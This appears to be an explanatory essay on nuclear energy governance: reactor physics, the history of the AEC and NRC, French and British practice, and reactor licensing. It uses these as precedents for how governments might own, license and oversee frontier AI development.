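# Nuclear energy governance as a precedent for advanced AI: public and private roles and their record

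## What nuclear power can do to outsiders, and who answers for it

Nuclear energy governance consists of the laws, agencies, insurance contracts and treaties that determine who may build and run a nuclear plant, who inspects it, and who pays when it harms somebody. The American version dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material, according to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). Private companies entered later, and governments and firms have since shared the work in proportions that vary considerably between countries. Some people now propose copying parts of this arrangement for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether that makes sense depends partly on what the nuclear rules are meant to prevent.

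### Fission, and the heat that remains

A power reactor uses heat from uranium to make steam, which drives a generator. The heat comes from the isotope U-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. (Isotopes of an element differ only in how many neutrons the nucleus contains.) The other 99.3% is U-238, which cannot keep a reaction going by itself. When a U-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes U-236, which is highly unstable. *The Fission Process and Heat Production*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, puts the chance that it then splits, or fissions, at about 80%. The fragments fly off at high speed and heat the fuel by making the surrounding atoms vibrate. Each fission also frees two or three neutrons, any of which may split another nucleus and so continue the chain reaction.

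Whether a reactor's power rises or falls depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. When *k* is 1, the power holds steady, a condition engineers call criticality. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Operators adjust *k* with control rods, which absorb neutrons, so inserting them lowers the power. In light-water reactors, which make up most of the world's fleet, the cooling water also affects *k* because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are more likely to split U-235. If the water overheats, it becomes less dense, slows fewer neutrons and lets more escape, so the power drops. In an emergency, the control rods enter the core within two to four seconds.

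Such a reactor also cannot explode the way a bomb does. Its fuel is around 5% U-235, and a nuclear explosive only becomes theoretically possible at about 20%, according to the physicist John Holdren in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*.

The serious danger begins after the chain reaction has stopped. Fission fragments are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, which the operator cannot stop with the control rods. The US Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992) gives the usual figures as roughly 7% of the previous power at the moment of shutdown, about 2% within an hour and about 1% within a day, with a much slower decline over the following weeks and months. In a large plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, 7% is 210 megawatts, and the 1% that remains a day later is still 30 megawatts (Touran 2011). In practice, removing that heat requires water, and usually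 pumps and electricity to move it.

If a reactor's cooling fails, the fuel's own heat can damage and eventually melt it. The fuel averages about 1,400°F (760°C) in normal operation. Above 1,800°F, the metal tubes around it can suffer damage. Sustained temperatures above 2,200°F (1,200°C) ruin the fuel on a large scale, and the ceramic pellets melt at around 5,200°F (2,900°C). A core melt does not by itself harm anyone outside the plant, because several barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the pellet and its tube, the sealed cooling circuit, and the containment building. Radioactive material escapes when these barriers fail together. In 2011, three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan suffered severe core damage and released hydrogen and radioactive material, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*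 (2014).

### How civil fuel technology leads towards a bomb

Most reactors cannot run on natural uranium. They need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope U-235. U-235 and the heavier U-238 behave identically in chemical reactions, so plants use their slight difference in mass to separate them, spinning uranium gas in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The U-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, operators link hundreds or thousands of them together.

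How much natural uranium the process consumes follows from simple book-keeping, because no atoms disappear. If *x*ₚ is the share of U-235 in the product, *x*f the share in the feed and *x*ₜ the share left in the waste stream, then

feed ÷ product = (*x*ₚ − *x*ₜ) ÷ (*x*f − *x*ₜ).

If natural uranium is at 0.7% and the waste stream is at 0.3%, one kilogram of reactor fuel at 5% needs 11.75 kilograms of feed. One kilogram at 93%, which weapon designers are said to prefer, needs 232. A country that already has reactor fuel and uses it as the feed needs only 19.7 kilograms of it to make a kilogram of bomb material, because the fuel plant has already removed 212 of the 231 kilograms of unwanted uranium. Engineers use the separative work unit, which reflects the minimum sorting that thermodynamics demands, to measure effort more accurately than mass does. By that measure, Holdren calculates that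 71% of the work for a bomb is complete by the time the uranium is ordinary reactor fuel.

Governments worry less about reactor fuel than about the plants that enrich it. *Uranium Enrichment* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) explains that the fuel poses little threat because, at low enrichment, the mass needed for an explosive chain reaction is too large for a practical weapon. A single large reactor needs about 146,000 separative work units of enrichment a year, which some 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply. On Holdren's figures, the same machines could instead enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 bombs of the simple gun type (one piece of uranium fired into another) or nearly 30 of the more efficient implosion type. The electricity to enrich uranium for one gun-type bomb would cost $100,000 to $150,000 at American industrial prices. These are theoretical capacities,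 and a country would still have to rearrange the machines and then build the weapon, but the same kind of centrifuge can serve both purposes.

Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. Some of the U-238 in a running reactor absorbs neutrons and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. It stays in the spent fuel until somebody extracts it in a chemical plant, a step called reprocessing. American scientists developed the method for the wartime bomb project, and some of the extracted plutonium went into the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, according to *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021).

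A large power reactor produces enough plutonium for a bomb within weeks, and the main obstacle to using it is getting it out of the spent fuel. The reactor discharges about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, of which about 1%, or 200 kilograms, is fissile plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes nuclear energy and checks that it stays peaceful, assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a first bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet on enrichment also gives the 1% figure, but says a bomb's worth would take very long to accumulate, which is inconsistent with these quantities. Spent fuel assemblies are large, heavy and so radioactive that the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Reprocessing*, considers them nearly impossible to steal. Separated plutonium is a concentrated powder without that protection.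 The group campaigns against reprocessing, but the physics supports its claim on this point.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that the civil plutonium stockpile is now far larger than the roughly 150 tons in weapons and weapon programmes. It puts civil stocks and surplus military plutonium together at about 400 tons, enough for 50,000 Nagasaki bombs on the IAEA's assumption about how much each bomb needs. American policy on reprocessing, which adds to the civil stockpile, has swung back and forth. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008) records that President Carter ended federal support for reprocessing to limit the spread of weapons material. An executive order of May 2025 made it national policy to recycle and reprocess fuel.

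### Three costs that the price of electricity leaves out

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. When a utility sells power to a customer, a third person bears part of the cost without having agreed to it. Nuclear power has three externalities that matter here.

Nuclear power can harm outsiders through accidents, the spread of weapons and long-lived contamination. Accidents can cause illness, force evacuations and leave land unusable. A plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium for paying customers also gives its host country much of what it needs to make a bomb. Long-lived contamination includes nuclear waste and the residue of uranium mining. Fission products can stay hazardous for thousands of years, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Nuclear Energy* (2025), and the United States still has no permanent repository for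 spent fuel.

Market incentives alone do not solve this problem. Without liability law, the operator owes its neighbours nothing, but the problem remains even where courts make the operator pay. In an invented example, a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A device that halves the risk for $2 million a year is worth having, since it avoids $5 million of expected harm annually. But if the company's entire assets, including the plant, are worth $5 billion, it cannot lose more than that. The device then saves the company only $250,000 a year in expected losses, and a company that looks only at its own accounts will not buy it. Such a company is called judgment-proof because its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause.

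The example is a little unfair to operators. A core melt destroys an expensive machine, so the owner already has a strong private reason to avoid one, and many precautions pay for themselves just by protecting the plant. The problem is that the owner bears only part of the total loss, and some of the rest falls on other operators. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton (2025), in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, observe that a mistake or natural disaster at one plant could ruin the industry worldwide, which gives each company an interest in how its competitors behave and helps explain why nuclear firms inspect one another.

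Weapons and waste are harder to price than accidents. A company that sells enrichment equipment receives the full price of the sale, but if the sale helps a state build a bomb, that state's neighbours bear the danger, and no court can make its government compensate them. The people harmed by waste may not have been born yet. A firm that discounts future costs at 5% a year treats a $1 million clean-up bill due in 200 years as worth about $58 today, and the firm will probably no longer exist when the bill is due.

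None of this shows that nuclear power costs society more than the alternatives. Burning coal and gas also harms outsiders, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists low emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants among nuclear power's basic advantages. If a government charged reactors for all their external costs but didn't charge fossil plants for theirs, it would push buyers towards fossil plants.

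### Who holds which role

Because prices don't account for the harm nuclear power can do to outsiders, institutions have to address it. The table lists the roles that governments and private bodies have taken on, with mostly American examples.

| Side | Role | What the holder does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Owner | Holds title to nuclear material or plants | The AEC under the 1946 act |
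| Public | Promoter | Pays for research, subsidises construction, sets targets for growth | The Department of Energy |
| Public | Regulator | Writes safety rules, grants licences, inspects, orders shutdowns | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975 |
| Public | Insurer of last resort | Stands behind losses too large for private cover | National governments |
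| Public | Treaty partner | Accepts limits and inspections in return for the same from others | Member states of the IAEA |
| Private | Vendor | Designs and sells reactors, fuel and parts | GE Hitachi |
| Private | Operator (licensee) | Runs the plant and bears responsibility for its safety | An electric utility |
| Private | Insurer | Sells cover against accidents, up to a limit | Pools of insurance companies |
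| Private | Peer reviewer | Sends experienced staff to examine other operators' plants | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the US, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) worldwide |

Real institutions don't always divide these roles neatly. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs reactors, belongs to the federal government, so operators are not always private. Financers also have a role, and in regulated electricity markets utilities could recover construction costs from their customers, which moved much of the financial risk onto people who had never chosen to invest. One body can also hold two conflicting roles, as the AEC did when it both promoted and regulated nuclear energy.

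That last combination raises the problem of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. This can happen without bribery. A single safety rule may cost one operator tens of millions of dollars and be worth a few dollars a year to each person living nearby, so the operator sends engineers and lawyers to every hearing while the neighbours stay at home. The regulator also depends on the operator for much of its information about the plant, and the people best qualified to inspect reactors have often worked for the industry or hope to. Over time, inspectors may come to share the owners' view of the plant.

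Regulatory capture is hard to prove. A lenient decision may simply be correct, and a regulator that hears only about accidents, never about the power stations that nobody built, may be too strict. Proving capture requires showing that the regulator favoured the industry against the evidence it had.

Pressure on a regulator can also come from the part of government that promotes nuclear power. In *What is a Chain Reaction?*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes itself as an independent agency. Yet Power Magazine reported that executive orders President Trump signed in May 2025 set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the existing fleet. The agency then issued new regulations and proposed rules for licensing advanced reactors. In the August 2026 update of *Nuclear Energy*, the Congressional Research Service attributes these changes to the orders and to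 a 2024 act of Congress that called for more efficient licensing. Formal independence does not protect a regulator from pressure by a government that promotes the industry, although elected officials are entitled to change a regulator's instructions and faster licensing need not be weaker.

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, software that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject and that takes very large amounts of specialised computing hardware to produce. They are mostly private, and commercial uses have driven their work from the start. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, one of these companies, has suggested an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. Vermeer gives three reasons why people find the comparison natural: both technologies have civil and military uses, both demand rare expertise and large resources,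 and some people regard both as capable of causing a global catastrophe. Among the differences he lists is that a finished AI model is a digital file, while uranium is a material inspectors can weigh. The American state also owned everything in nuclear energy before it let companies in, whereas companies developed AI first and governments are still deciding which of the public roles they want.

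## From state monopoly to private operators, and the split between promoter and regulator

### One owner, with contractors at the controls

At the end of the Second World War, the American government owned nearly every nuclear plant in the country, having built them to make bombs. Congress kept nuclear production under government ownership with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made the new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. This included power reactors, since a reactor that runs on uranium also makes plutonium. The only exemption was for research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC also took ownership of the material itself. It had to compensate existing owners, and it could supply laboratories and hospitals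 with quantities too small for a weapon.

The AEC could pay companies to produce material in its facilities, provided that each contract required the company to report on its work, accept frequent inspections, obey the AEC's safety and security rules and get permission before subcontracting. Companies could earn fees this way, but they could not own a plant of any size or sell electricity from one. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), the law also restricted technical information so tightly that utilities could do little planning. Walker was the NRC's staff historian, but he is quite critical of its predecessor, the AEC. He calls his account of the years after 1971 preliminary.

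### Bringing in the utilities

Congress replaced the law in 1954 because officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in civil nuclear power and win prestige and allies. An expected shortage of electricity had little to do with it. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The new Act let companies own and run reactors under an AEC licence and opened up much of the technical data. But under section 52 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the government owned all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, so utilities could own their reactors but had to borrow the fuel. Congress ended that arrangement in 1964.

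Utilities were slow to build nuclear plants because nuclear electricity was certain to cost more than coal power for years. In January 1955 the AEC tried to attract them with its power demonstration reactor program. It offered to do research in its own laboratories, subsidise further research by industry and waive its fuel charges for seven years, while the companies would pay for construction and the other running costs. By August five power companies had announced plans for plants, two of them without government help. Several Democrats in Congress thought this far too slow, and in 1956 they proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself. Congress narrowly defeated the bill, but the threat of government-built plants remained, and the AEC badly needed private projects to show that its approach was working. The utilities also wanted protection against accident claims, which Congress provided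 in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

Some engineers disliked the order of these events. One recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that he had expected detailed development and experiments on every component before anyone built a plant. Instead, the AEC financed teams of builders and utilities, and each team followed its own intuitive ideas. By 1962, six sizeable power reactors had started up, and none could compete with coal.

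The vendors' breakthrough came in 1963, when General Electric offered to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The trade called this a turnkey contract, because the utility would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money on the contract but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse followed, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts before they stopped offering them. But Walker reports that utilities bought four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear made up 49% of the generating capacity they ordered.

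Vendors were also selling designs of 800 and 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run a plant larger than about 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload of licences and inspections grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as many cases to handle. Utilities also wanted to build nearer to cities, which saved money on transmission lines. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes how the AEC let them, although many experts, including some AEC officials, considered distance the most important protection against a radioactive release.

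### One agency, two jobs

The 1954 Act told the AEC, which still made nuclear weapons, to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. These aims overlapped to some extent, since a bad accident could have ended the young industry, and AEC officials knew that. But they felt more pressure to promote nuclear power than to regulate it. If nobody ordered reactors, the failure would be visible within the year, whereas an open safety question might well turn out to have a good answer. Walker argues that officials found it easier to assume that safety problems would be solved than to assume that reactors would be built. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation might kill the benefits of nuclear power at birth.

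Licensing had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, and the AEC required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the site without undue risk. Once the plant was built, the company applied for a licence to operate it. This allowed construction to begin while research on unsettled questions continued, which was practical for a new technology but risky.

#### The Fermi 1 permit

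In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1 at Lagoona Beach in Michigan, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a reactor that uses fast neutrons to turn U-238 into plutonium and makes more fuel than it consumes. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with light-water reactors. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the Commission privately that they lacked the information to say this reactor could run at this site without endangering the public.

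The AEC did not publish that advice. Murray disclosed it in June at a congressional hearing on the AEC's budget. A day earlier the chairman, Lewis Strauss, had let slip that he planned to attend the plant's groundbreaking, though the AEC had not yet approved the plant. The AEC would show the report to its oversight committee in Congress only in confidence, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. On 2 August it granted the permit by three votes to one, with the word "conditional" inserted. Commissioner Harold Vance said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," and explained that waiting for reasonable assurance might delay an important programme.

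Congress reacted in 1957 by establishing the advisory committee in law, requiring that its reports on licence applications be published, and requiring public hearings on every reactor. Congressional staff also considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it for the time being, mainly because they expected a purely regulatory agency to struggle to recruit qualified people.

Three labour unions fought the permit. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, the AEC upheld it in 1959 after formal hearings, but an appeals court then set it aside. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the Supreme Court restored it, holding that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure in which the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until the company asked to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the Act required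 a safety finding for licences and treated a construction permit as a licence.

Douglas also warned that once a company has spent millions on a plant, the momentum is on its side. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" he wrote. A 1974 opinion in *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* quotes the passage alongside a study's finding that for nuclear power plants the step from permit to operating licence had been automatic. The finding fits his prediction but doesn't prove it, because a regulator that settled every problem during construction would also end up licensing every plant.

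Fermi 1 received its licence for high-power operation in December 1965. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi*, a zirconium plate at the bottom of the vessel came loose the following October and obstructed the coolant, and part of the core melted. Inspectors found that no radioactivity had escaped to the environment, and nobody was hurt (Los Angeles Times, *50 years after 'we almost lost Detroit'*, 2016). In *Meltdown Proof*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the operators should have investigated abnormally high fuel temperatures in the summer of 1966 instead of rearranging the fuel.

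What the AEC's commissioners said and did in 1956 is better evidence against the agency than the accident is. They hid an acknowledged gap in the safety case from the people entitled to know about it, then issued the permit because they believed the programme could not wait. The accident is weaker evidence because the experts had said only that they did not know enough, not that the core would melt, and the public came to no harm.

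#### Calvert Cliffs and the price of delay

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions. For the AEC, the main issue was waste heat, which nuclear plants discharge in large amounts into rivers and bays, where it can harm fish. The AEC had maintained that it had no legal authority over any hazard except radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to extend its authority if they did not hold coal and oil plants to the same conditions, because it feared nuclear power would become less competitive.

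In December 1970 the AEC issued rules under the new Act. Its staff would write an environmental statement for each plant, but the boards that reviewed the staff's work at licensing hearings would ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them. Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation at hearings announced before March 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. The D.C. Circuit, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), ruled that the AEC's reading of the statute "makes a mockery of the Act". The judges thought it unrealistic to rely on outsiders, who would not always have the information, energy and money to challenge the staff.

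The AEC had defended the March 1971 date as a way to avoid unreasonable delays to urgently needed power plants. A pure regulator might have said something similar, and the AEC's staff was overwhelmed with applications. But how urgently the country needs the plants is a promoter's question, and the AEC used its answer to limit a review that Congress had ordered. According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, compliance would force the agency to reconsider all the permits it had issued before March 1971.

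The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal. In October 1971 he told an industry meeting that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles and would instead act as a referee for the public.

#### The emergency-cooling hearings

The most damaging dispute concerned decay heat, which the fuel keeps producing after shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Engineers had long regarded the containment building as the last defence if that system failed. But reactors grew much faster than their containments, and in 1967 an AEC task force conceded that a molten core might break through. Protecting the public now depended heavily on the emergency cooling.

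Nobody had properly tested the emergency cooling system. The AEC had planned an experimental reactor to do so since the early 1960s, but it diverted money from this and other safety research to the breeder reactor, over the protests of its regulatory staff and outside advisers. Late in 1970, researchers in Idaho began preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the water out through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the new water left through the same break without reaching the core.

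The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional overseers. In June 1971 it issued interim cooling standards without holding a hearing. When the Union of Concerned Scientists tried to contest those standards in a single plant's licensing case, the board refused to hear the challenge because a general proceeding was coming. The D.C. Circuit later described this sequence in a ruling on the case.

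The general hearings began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. Scientists from the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. The final rule made only small changes to the interim standards, though Walker considers them important. The AEC's engineers may therefore not have been far wrong, especially since the model in Idaho differed from a real reactor in much more than size. But the agency had underfunded the research that could have settled the matter and then concealed an unfavorable result, and after that it had trouble persuading people.

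The AEC could be strict when strictness cost little and did not delay a plant. In 1968, most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity that its limits allowed in liquids, and less than 1% of what they allowed in gases. In 1971, the AEC proposed design targets that would cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold, over the industry's protests.

### What the split of 1974 changed

Critics had demanded separate agencies for years, but the final push came from President Nixon. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, presumably to license them faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the AEC's development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The regulatory work went to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

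The main gain was that regulators now made the final decisions. Under the AEC, the commissioners who ruled on safety objections were also accountable to Congress for how many reactors were being built. The NRC's commissioners had no such responsibility, and they could not spend money meant for safety on a breeder reactor.

Much else stayed the same after the split. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished licences, and it still depended on operators for information. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Presidents can also still influence a separate agency, as the executive orders of 2025 showed. An earlier split could not by itself have prevented the Fermi 1 permit, because an independent regulator would have been bound by the same law, which let a company build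 first and prove safety later.

### France and Britain

France kept promotion, construction and oversight within the state for much longer. The government created Électricité de France (EDF) in 1946 by nationalising the power companies, and EDF built most of the country's reactors in large standardised series after the 1973 oil shock. The safety regulator began in 1973 as an office in the industry ministry, which also ran the nuclear programme. Until 2002, its technical experts worked for the state's nuclear research body, which had developed much of the technology. Parliament made the regulator an independent authority only in 2006, when every reactor in service had been running for years.

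Fuel melted in two older French reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980, but France has had no accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima. Separating the promoter from the regulator is therefore not strictly necessary for a tolerable safety record. However, EDF had advantages that American utilities lacked, such as a single design team and an owner that could plan decades ahead. One country's record is also weak evidence, since it may partly reflect luck, and Japan, where the ministry that promoted nuclear power also housed the regulator, had a much worse outcome.

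Independence did change behaviour in France. In 2016 the regulator made EDF shut five reactors early to check steel parts with too much carbon. It found the same kind of defect in the pressure vessel of a new reactor at Flamanville, but the builders had already installed the vessel. In 2018 the regulator accepted it on condition that EDF later replace the lid. The decision may well have been sound engineering, but the regulator was in roughly the position Douglas had warned about, having to judge something very expensive that was already built.

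Britain also began with state bodies that designed, built and ran the plants. Parliament established a licensing inspectorate in 1959, after a fire at the Windscale plutonium works, and in 1975 the inspectorate moved from the energy ministry to the national workplace-safety agency. In 1989 ministers tried to sell the nuclear stations along with the rest of the electricity industry, but had to withdraw them once investors saw what running and dismantling them would cost. A second attempt in 1996 succeeded because the state kept the oldest stations and put only the eight newest into a private company, British Energy.

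Six years later wholesale electricity prices fell and British Energy ran out of money. Its reactors had to be kept cool even if it went bankrupt, so the government lent it up to £650 million. In the later restructuring, the government also took on much of the cost of the company's old spent fuel and guaranteed the decommissioning of its reactors. In 2009 EDF, which was majority-owned by the French state, bought the company and with it Britain's privatised reactors. Privatisation had given private investors the profits while prices were high but left the public liable for the worst losses.

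### Who should own advanced AI, and who should check it

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a state-led AI project run as a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. The project would carry out the largest training runs, the months-long computations that produce new models, at facilities with strict security. He thinks this could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects led by big technology companies or a single state. He also expects the largest runs to need hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment by 2030, which would exclude nearly everyone else anyway. He considers control feasible because many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His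 argument depends on better models continuing to require more computing power.

The 1946 Act gives this idea some support. An owner can write security rules into its contracts and send inspectors whenever it likes, without waiting for a licence application. But Congress could nationalise nuclear energy cheaply because the government had paid for nearly all of it. A government that nationalised AI would owe enormous compensation. If it negotiated a partnership instead, the companies would help set the terms.

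A bigger difficulty is that a state-led project recreates the double mandate to promote and regulate in a stronger form. The AEC bent its procedures to get reactors built even when they belonged to others. A government that had put its own money and prestige into a model would be judging its own project, and the rivalry that makes a national project attractive would also make it hard to stop. Murray's race with the Soviet Union sped up the AEC without pressure from shareholders. Allied governments might object to a dangerous run, but they would have invested in it too.

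Licensing private developers at least gives someone other than the owner the power to refuse a project. Belfield also sketches this route, in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval both before training and before release. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the existing federal reporting duties. Private investors would bear the cost of failed designs, as General Electric and Westinghouse did with their turnkey plants. British Energy is a warning against relying on this once a society depends on the product, although a bankrupt AI company could switch off its models, while a reactor keeps producing decay heat after shutdown.

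Belfield's two approvals closely resemble the AEC's two steps and have the same problem. By the time a regulator can test a finished model, the developer has spent billions and wants to sell it. Making the hard decision at the first approval helps only up to a point because, as Belfield notes, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. But evaluators can test a model at intervals during training, whereas nobody could run Fermi 1 until it was built, so an AI regulator could attach conditions to each stage before the developer has spent the full amount.

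Several governments already combine promotion and oversight of AI. The US Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business, houses the federal centre that tests frontier models. In June 2025 the department renamed this body from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the ministry that is also responsible for attracting AI investment. The comparison with the AEC is limited because neither body issues licences. Both can lose credibility, but neither can approve a licence too easily. The European Commission's AI Office is a closer match, because it enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models and also supports European AI development. Belfield would deliberately give his proposed international AI agency both jobs, promoting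 access to the technology and monitoring compliance.

The objection that congressional staff raised in the 1950s to splitting the AEC applies to AI with some force. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, companies pay them very well, and a small separate regulator might be weak. Until governments can staff such an agency, they could copy the more modest reform of 1957 and publish their evaluators' conclusions about each model before its release, leaving out details that would help an attacker. With Fermi 1, outsiders learned of the experts' doubts only because one commissioner disclosed them.

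## Licensing and inspection: how an operator must show that a plant is safe

### One reactor's fifteen years

An American company must persuade the NRC that a reactor will be safe before loading any fuel. Southern Nuclear began this process in March 2008, when it applied to build two reactors beside an existing pair at Vogtle in Georgia. It applied for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The NRC had introduced this procedure in 1989, mainly because utilities feared they would finish a plant and then never get permission to run it. Under a combined licence, the agency has to settle most safety questions before the company builds the reactor. This also partly addresses Justice Douglas's worry that a regulator would be reluctant to refuse permission to run a plant that had already been built.

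The core of an application is the safety analysis report, which runs to thousands of pages. It covers the site's earthquake and flood risks, its neighbours, every important system in the plant, staff training, and calculations of what would happen in a range of accidents. Southern could leave much of the design to Westinghouse, the vendor, because the NRC was reviewing that design separately for any utility that wanted to use it. The NRC's staff then went through the application chapter by chapter, sent Southern written questions, and published an evaluation in 2011. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts about Fermi 1 the AEC had kept from the public, also reviewed the application and reported publicly.

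Neighbours can demand a hearing if they raise a specific objection and show that the plant would affect them. Environmental groups did so at Vogtle over harm to the Savannah River, and lost in 2009. The commissioners must also hold their own hearing even if nobody objects, and in September 2011 they questioned the staff and the company for two days. They granted the licence the following February by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it because he wanted a binding promise that the company would make the changes learned from Fukushima before the plant started operating.

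The licence listed tests and inspections, each with a result that the finished plant had to achieve. The final count for the first reactor was 398. In August 2022 the NRC found that the reactor had achieved all the required results and let Southern load the fuel. Commercial operation began in July 2023.

### Accidents on a list

Because no applicant can analyse every possible accident, NRC rules and guidance set out a range of design-basis accidents that the plant must survive without serious harm to the public. These include a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, a control rod shooting out of the core and a ruptured steam line. For each, the applicant makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and calculates whether the plant stays within fixed limits. After a pipe break, for example, the hottest fuel tube must stay below 2,200°F, a limit that came out of the emergency-cooling hearings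 of the 1970s.

The applicant must also assume that one safety component, such as a pump, valve or generator, fails at the worst moment. This single-failure criterion is why reactors have at least two of most safety systems. An inspector can check it with a wiring diagram and no statistics. Its weakness is that it applies equally to likely and extremely unlikely failures, and mostly doesn't cover two components failing together.

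In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, including systems designed to back each other up. Operators kept the core covered with pumps meant for other jobs. The NRC then tightened its rules on keeping the cables of duplicate systems apart. The problem recurred in 2021, when NRC inspectors found safety cables too close together at the new Vogtle reactor and Southern had to correct the work.

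Besides duplicating equipment, engineers use defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes a release. An advisory group to the IAEA set out five layers in 1996. Good design and construction should prevent faults, and control systems should catch those that still happen. Emergency systems deal with the design-basis accidents. If those systems fail, the operator needs some way to limit damage to the core and keep the containment closed. If radioactive material still escapes, evacuation and other emergency measures protect people nearby. The layers provide less protection if they all need the same electricity supply, because losing it could disable several of them at once.

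### Living with the licence

A licence includes technical specifications, which are the conditions under which the reactor may run. If one of two emergency generators breaks down, a typical specification gives the operator 72 hours to repair it before the reactor must shut down. If both break down, the operator has two hours to get one back. Staff also have to start each generator regularly to show that it works. The operator cannot relax these requirements unless the NRC amends the licence.

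The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. They can go anywhere in the plant at any hour, watch tests, sit in on meetings and read the operator's records of its own faults. The agency reassigns them after at most seven years so that they do not become too friendly with the people they inspect. Specialists from regional offices also visit to inspect specific areas, such as welding or fire protection.

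Under the system the NRC adopted in 2000, as it stood before the rule changes of 2025–26, inspectors graded each problem by its importance to safety. A green finding meant that the operator should fix the fault on its own. White, yellow and red findings brought progressively more inspection, and a plant whose performance became unacceptable had to stay shut. The NRC could also fine operators and issue orders. This range of responses let the agency act on a small fault without closing the plant.

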